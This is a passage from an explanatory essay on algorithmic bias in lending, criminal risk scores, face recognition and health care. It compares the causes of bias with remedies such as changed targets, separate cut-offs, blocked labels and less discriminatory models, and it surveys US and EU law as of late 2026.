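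Changing the labels usually did more damage, and Ceccon and colleagues conclude that label bias is more critical than under-representation. On COMPAS, however, the gap hardly changed even when they labelled every Black defendant without a new arrest as a reoffender. The other inputs revealed little about race, so the false labels also made the model worse at identifying white defendants who were not rearrested. The gap stayed about the same because both groups were worse off, so it is a poor measure of the total harm.

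Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, when 20 per cent of a group's favourable labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. Most of their averages support this, but the evidence is weak. For German loans, leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. They warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion.

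These experiments isolate the effect of an added fault, but they don't show which fault caused the original disparity. The COMPAS test data still record arrests instead of crimes, so any label bias already in the arrests remains. The experiments also use a new model, whose inputs include one of COMPAS's own scores. Across the datasets, label bias tends to do more harm when other inputs reveal who belongs to the group. But the same added fault opened a gap of 48 points in the X-ray data and almost none in the COMPAS data, so this shared tendency isn't evidence that one cause lay behind both the lending and COMPAS failures.

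### The mortgage replication

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a stronger claim. They argue that any model trained to predict a biased outcome as accurately as possible will enlarge the bias, and that mortgages confirm what they found with COMPAS. The mortgage evidence comes from Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, who used nearly 2.9 million American applications from 2019. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether the lender had approved each application, and compared its predictions with the lenders' decisions:

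| | Lenders' decisions | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| Other applicants approved | 39.6% | 33.7% |
| Ratio of the approval rates | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Gap in approval rates, in points | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| Ratio of the refusal rates | 1.36 | 1.34 |

Zou and Khern-am-nuai rely on the ratio of approval rates, which fell by 13 percentage points. But the gap between the approval rates grew by only about one point. They do not report the ratio of refusal rates, which moved slightly towards equality. The clearest change is that the model approved fewer people of every race.

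A cut-off can produce such a pattern without any bias in the data. Suppose lenders approve 80 per cent of applicants with strong files and 30 per cent of those with weak files, whatever their race. In one group, 60 of every 100 applicants have strong files, and in the other, 20 do. The lenders will then approve 60 of every 100 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second. A model that approves anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of approval will approve everyone with a strong file and nobody with a weak one, which means 60 in the first group and 20 in the second. The ratio of the second group's approvals to the first's falls from 0.67 to 0.33, although the lenders treated equal files equally and the model estimated every chance correctly.

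The accuracy gaps in the two studies also run in opposite directions, a contrast that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not discuss. Their COMPAS model was less accurate for Black people than for others (81 against 90 per cent), while the mortgage models were more accurate for Black applicants (92 against 87 per cent). Each paper presents its own gap as evidence of bias. A simpler explanation for the mortgage result is that lenders had refused 82 per cent of Black applicants, so a model that nearly always predicted refusal for them would usually be right.

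The mortgage data also do not show that lenders' decisions were biased to begin with. Like The Markup's analysis, the study used public records without credit scores, so it could not compare applicants of equal risk. It also counted 62 per cent of all applications as declined, far more than lenders usually refuse, perhaps because it included withdrawn or incomplete applications.

The mortgage model copied lenders' decisions and the COMPAS model copied COMPAS's own scores, so the replication cannot show that predictions of default and rearrest share a fault. It does show that when a model copies decisions and applies a cut-off, the less common result can become even rarer. This could happen even if all the original decisions were fair.

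## Which remedy answers which cause

If the three systems failed for different reasons, a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another. Most remedies act on a single part of a prediction system:

| Cause | Remedy that acts on it | Remedy that leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | More varied training data | A different target variable |
| Thin files | More information about each borrower | More borrowers in the training data |
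| Label bias | A different target variable | More records of the same kind |
| A target that suits the lender but not the borrower | Limits on what lenders may charge for | A more accurate model |
| Training that treats insults like harmless mistakes | A higher cut-off or a blocked label | A longer list of labels |
| Structural difference | Policies that change the circumstances behind it | Better data or a better model |
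| Human decisions | Written reasons, monitoring and appeals | Any change to the model alone |

Setting different cut-offs for different groups can offset several of these causes but doesn't remove any of them. A search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that does the job about as well with a smaller gap between groups, can change anything the model's builder controls.

### More varied data

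*Gender Shades* had found that commercial software often mistook dark-skinned women for men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether the bad publicity had changed anything. They tested the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named (Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which makes Face++) and two that it had not (Amazon and Kairos). The table gives the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the group each service handled worst and the group it handled best:

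| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for dark-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Accuracy for light-skinned men did not fall, so these companies did not have to trade one group's accuracy for another's.

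The portraits were the same in both rounds, so any flaws in the photos had not made correct answers impossible. This is only weak evidence against Yonatan Zunger's emphasis on lighting and contrast in the Google Photos case, because portraits of members of parliament are usually better lit than concert snapshots.

In their statements, the companies stressed better training data, but they did not publish the data or say whether they had also changed the models. It is also unclear how much the publicity mattered. Amazon and Kairos did worse than these companies in 2018, but nobody had tested them the year before, so they may have been improving too.

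A company can also make its figures look better by changing what it counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for dark-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 per cent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

Improvement on one task may not carry over to others. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 programs, most of the industry's, could tell whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

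Collecting the missing pictures can harm the people it is meant to help. Google's contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans, which Google executives called "very disturbing" in 2019, according to The New York Times. IBM took photos from Flickr for a more diverse dataset, and Flickr's users had no idea that their pictures would end up in a face-recognition project. Companies could avoid both problems by properly asking people for permission and paying them fairly, though this makes the remedy slower and more expensive.

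Rebalancing old records is cheaper than collecting new ones. Amsterdam tried it with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the trial in 2025. The first version, trained on past investigations, wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones. The developers then gave some of the records more weight than others, which removed most of the gap. But in a 2023 pilot with about 1,600 real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreign ones, and women more often than men. It was also no better than the city's staff at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

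Reweighting changed only the balance of the training data. The model was still trained to predict earlier investigators' conclusions, which existed only for people someone had chosen to investigate. A model that treats those people evenly may not treat ordinary applicants evenly, which is one plausible reason for the reversal. Another is chance, because a pilot of this size produces few wrong flags in each group. In either case, a gap that closes on old records may reopen when the system is used on new applicants.

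For a lender, more varied data would mean more facts about each borrower, such as rent payments, rather than more borrowers. Adding more arrest records to COMPAS would only repeat whatever bias the arrests contain.

### A different target

The best-documented case of a changed target comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selects very sick patients for a programme of extra help by predicting what their care will cost. They had the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified for the programme automatically. The software referred the rest of the top 45 per cent to their doctors, who could enrol them.

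At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Yet the score was well calibrated for cost: Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. Black patients may have found it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, or may have had reasons to trust doctors less.

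Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, which did not include race, and changed only the outcome:

| Outcome predicted | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
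| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is a nearly ideal intervention test. Changing the predicted outcome to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients at the top of the list. But the new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that mainly wants to save money.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a new target that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

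That figure somewhat overstates the remedy's success. Some improvement was bound to follow because the new target included a measure of health and the test also measured health. Diagnoses also undercount illness in people who rarely see a doctor. However, blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia had also shown Black patients to be sicker than white patients with the same score, so the original bias was not just a product of how doctors record diagnoses.

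Doctors' discretion did much less. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking as many patients from each score band as the doctors did, but at random, would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference well within the range of chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", which was true at a hospital that had already recorded a better measure than cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data, to identify the least biased of the same three outcomes. But this method, too, can only choose among outcomes that somebody has recorded.

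The nearest equivalent for COMPAS would be to predict arrests for violence, over which police have less discretion, instead of all arrests. In ProPublica's file for the violence score, 443 of 3,178 Black defendants (14 per cent) and 206 of 2,265 white defendants (9 per cent) had a new arrest for violence within two years. The gap in base rates is 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for all arrests in ProPublica's original file.

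The smaller numbers make the model's estimates less precise. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so the 206 arrests for violence have an error of about 14, or 7 per cent. For the 966 white defendants with a new arrest of any kind, the error is about 31, or 3 per cent. To predict violence as precisely as arrests in general, a developer would need data on nearly five times as many white defendants, which would take years to collect in a single county.

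The change would also achieve less than it did in the hospital. COMPAS already has a violence score, and its false positive rates are almost as unequal as those of the general score. The base rates for violent arrests differ by fewer percentage points than those for all arrests, but the ratio between them is larger, at about 1.5 instead of 1.3. Arrests for violence may also have their own bias, possibly one that understates the risk of Black defendants. Convictions would leave out some mistaken arrests, but they would add the decisions of prosecutors and juries, and courts have no measure of crime as direct as a blood test is of illness.

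In lending, a company whose model copies earlier staff decisions, as Earnest's allegedly did, can predict repayment instead.

### Different cut-offs

An institution that cannot fix its data or its target can still change what it does with the scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose a rule that they call equal opportunity. A lender follows it if people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group:

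P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

The rule does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. A stricter rule, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among them. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates overall, whether or not the groups repay equally often.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender sets a separate cut-off for each group without changing the score. Suppose that with a single cut-off of 620, the lender approves 80 of every 100 reliable applicants in group A and 50 of every 100 in group B. It can raise the cut-off for A and lower it for B until it approves the same share of reliable applicants in each group, say 70 of every 100. Many pairs of cut-offs would work, and the lender chooses the most profitable.

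Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as a defaulter after 90 days without paying on any account, and assumed that a lender breaks even on a group of borrowers if 18 per cent of them default in this sense. A loan to a defaulter then costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as a missed chance to lend to someone reliable. The table compares each rule with the highest profit possible, which requires separate cut-offs for each race and no concern for fairness:

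| Rule | Share of the highest profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would repay their loans, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants when the lender used one cut-off for everyone. Equal opportunity removed this gap and reduced the lender's profit by 7 per cent. Equalised odds reduced profit more because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender could sort each group only as accurately as the group with the least accurate scores.

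Hardt and colleagues see the cost that equal opportunity imposes on lenders as an advantage. If a group's credit files contain little information, a lender ordinarily refuses many members who would repay, and loses little by doing so. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve them along with a number of people who will default, and can reduce these losses by finding better information. The remedy does not add information to the files itself, but it gives the lender a reason to do so.

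There are two practical objections. The lender has to know each applicant's race and treat people with the same score differently because of it, which American lending law forbids. Some of the extra borrowers will also default, which harms them as well as the lender, since they may lose a house or be unable to borrow for years.

Equal opportunity also leaves a biased label where it was. Suppose that 50 people in each of two groups would repay if a loan company treated them fairly. The records are right about group A, and the lender approves 40 of the 50. In group B, the company that collected earlier payments was quick to declare people in default, so the records wrongly count 10 of the 50 as defaulters. The model has learned from these records and gives people like them low scores. The lender approves 32 of the 40 recorded as reliable and 2 of the other 10. On paper, both groups have an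 approval rate of 80 per cent, and the rule is satisfied. In truth, the rate in group B is 34 out of 50, or 68 per cent. (The check would have worked if the mistakes in the records had nothing to do with the scores.)

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test doesn't prove that a system is fair, and they advise developers to choose reliable target variables. They also prove that the test cannot identify the cause of a gap. One hypothetical lender uses a record of financial activity together with the language that applicants speak at home, which predicts default only because it reveals their ethnic group. Another uses only wealth, which in this example determines who can repay, and one group has less of it. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that scores, defaults and group membership follow the same pattern in both cases. Any test based only on these three facts therefore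 gives both lenders the same result.

The sensible remedies differ, though. The first lender could stop asking about language. The second has found a structural difference, and separate cut-offs would be a kind of compensation for it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the inputs mean.

For COMPAS, separate cut-offs could equalise errors in predicting arrests, but not necessarily errors in predicting crime.

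### Withholding an output

Google could block the gorilla label without finding the cause of the failure. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test with 40,000 pictures, in which the app easily found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked these words. Searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans still worked.

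By 2023, searches for baboons and orangutans had stopped working too, according to The New York Times. The block seems to have grown even though computer vision had improved greatly. Apple's photo app could not find most primates either, except where the word "gorilla" appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple did not explain why. Neither test shows whether the blocks are still in place at the end of 2026.

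A Google spokesman said in 2023 that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This is reasonable, since hardly anyone needs an app to find their gorilla pictures, and repeating the insult even once would do a lot of damage. The block also works immediately, and Google can use it without knowing whether the training photos, the lighting or something else caused the error. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while".

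The case against a permanent block is that it keeps users from knowing whether the fault has been fixed. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, suspected that Google's and Apple's software could now tell apes from people but that the companies feared for their reputations. If he is right, the block is only a precaution, but if the software still confuses people with apes, the same confusion may affect labels that nobody thought to block. Jacky Alciné, whose photos had started the affair, was dismayed to learn that the label was still missing and said he would never have faith in such software.

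A block also covers only the words on the list, so it would not have corrected the similar error in Google's Nest camera.

Withholding an output is a good remedy only when doing nothing is acceptable. If a photo has no label, the user scrolls a little longer. If a court withholds a risk score, the judge still has to decide whether to release the defendant, and judges' decisions also differ by race. If a lender withholds its decision, the applicant does not get the loan.

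### Less discriminatory alternatives

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues write that "there are almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy". They argue that firms using models for decisions about credit, housing and jobs should therefore have a duty to look for one with a smaller disparity. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite the range of equally accurate models against the view that making a model fairer must make it less accurate.

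Here is how two equally accurate models can differ. A lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 Black and 600 white applicants would repay. One model relies on the length of the credit history and the other on how steady the applicant's bank balance is:

| | Credit history | Bank balance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Black applicants wrongly refused | 30 of 200 (15%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Reliable white applicants wrongly refused | 30 of 600 (5%) | 45 of 600 (7.5%) |
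| Unreliable applicants wrongly approved | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 900 |

The lender has no business reason to prefer the model based on credit history, and may never have noticed the other one, because ordinary training stops at the first model that is accurate enough. Searching for alternatives takes some computer time and, unlike separate cut-offs, can produce a model that applies the same formula to everyone.

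However, a lender that searches many models for a smaller gap in approvals can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that each have a real gap of 10 percentage points, and chance moves each measured gap up or down by about 1.5 points. The best of the 100 will appear to have a gap of about 6 points by luck. On new applicants, its gap will be 10 points again. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that a definition based on numbers alone does not work without fresh data to compare the models on, and that the law has to ask whether a search was reasonable. They also show that finding the best alternative can be computationally very hard, but that this is a weak excuse because a firm can often find a good one.

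A biased target variable is a deeper problem, because it leads the search to favour the wrong model. The alternative must serve its purpose "about as well" as the original, and people usually judge this by how well it predicts the recorded outcome. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, a search that measured success by arrests would have rejected the better score, the one that left out neighbourhood.

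A search is also unlikely to find information that isn't in the files. Blattner and Nelson's separate and reweighted models were in effect a small search, and they barely changed the gap in accuracy. Albanesi and Vamossy's model did more, so a search is still worth trying. It works best when the disparity comes from an arbitrary choice among inputs or ways of fitting the model. It is the wrong remedy for thin files, and it can make label bias seem acceptable.

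### The law at the end of 2026

Whether American lenders have to look for such alternatives depends on disparate impact law, which the federal government has been abandoning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Until this year, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims, and a lender with a legitimate business reason for its policy could still lose if a less harmful policy would have served the same purpose.

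The CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed this test. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July and states that the Act does not authorise claims based on it. A lender still breaks the law if it treats applicants differently because of their race or sex, or deliberately uses a neutral fact as a stand-in for either. But the three faults most relevant to lending models (label bias, thin files and an arbitrary choice of model) can all arise without any intention to discriminate.

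Two other changes in the rule affect remedies. Cooley notes that for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for programmes meant for people who would otherwise not get credit. These programmes were one way for people to build the payment history they lacked. Decisions about where to open branches and advertise also no longer count, by themselves, as discouraging people from applying. That makes it harder to challenge disparities that arise before anyone applies.

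In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Lawsuits have been filed on both sides of the issue. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts asked a federal court to overturn the CFPB's changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case.

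The federal Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and may still allow disparate impact claims. States can also still act against lenders under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. New Jersey has a new disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

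The objection is strong against separate cut-offs for each race, but weaker against a less discriminatory alternative that never uses an applicant's race, such as the bank-balance model in the example. Even with that model, the lender has to know or guess the race of past applicants to measure the gap, and chooses the model partly because of the result. The courts have to decide how far that counts as a decision based on race.

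These laws cover credit and housing, so they do not help a defendant with a COMPAS score. Defendants can appeal to the constitutional right to equal protection, but they generally have to prove intentional discrimination, and a gap in error rates does not prove it. In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also set limits on how judges in that state can use the scores.

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems before anyone has to prove harm. Its high-risk uses include judging creditworthiness and, in law enforcement, assessing the risk that someone will offend. Providers of such systems must check their training data for bias, make sure the data represent the people concerned, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products,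 such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028 under the same amendment.

The Act's duties cover training data, testing and human oversight, so they address under-representation and careless deployment fairly well. They address label bias less well, because arrest records do not measure crime, however thoroughly a provider checks them. An app that sorts holiday photos is not on the high-risk list.
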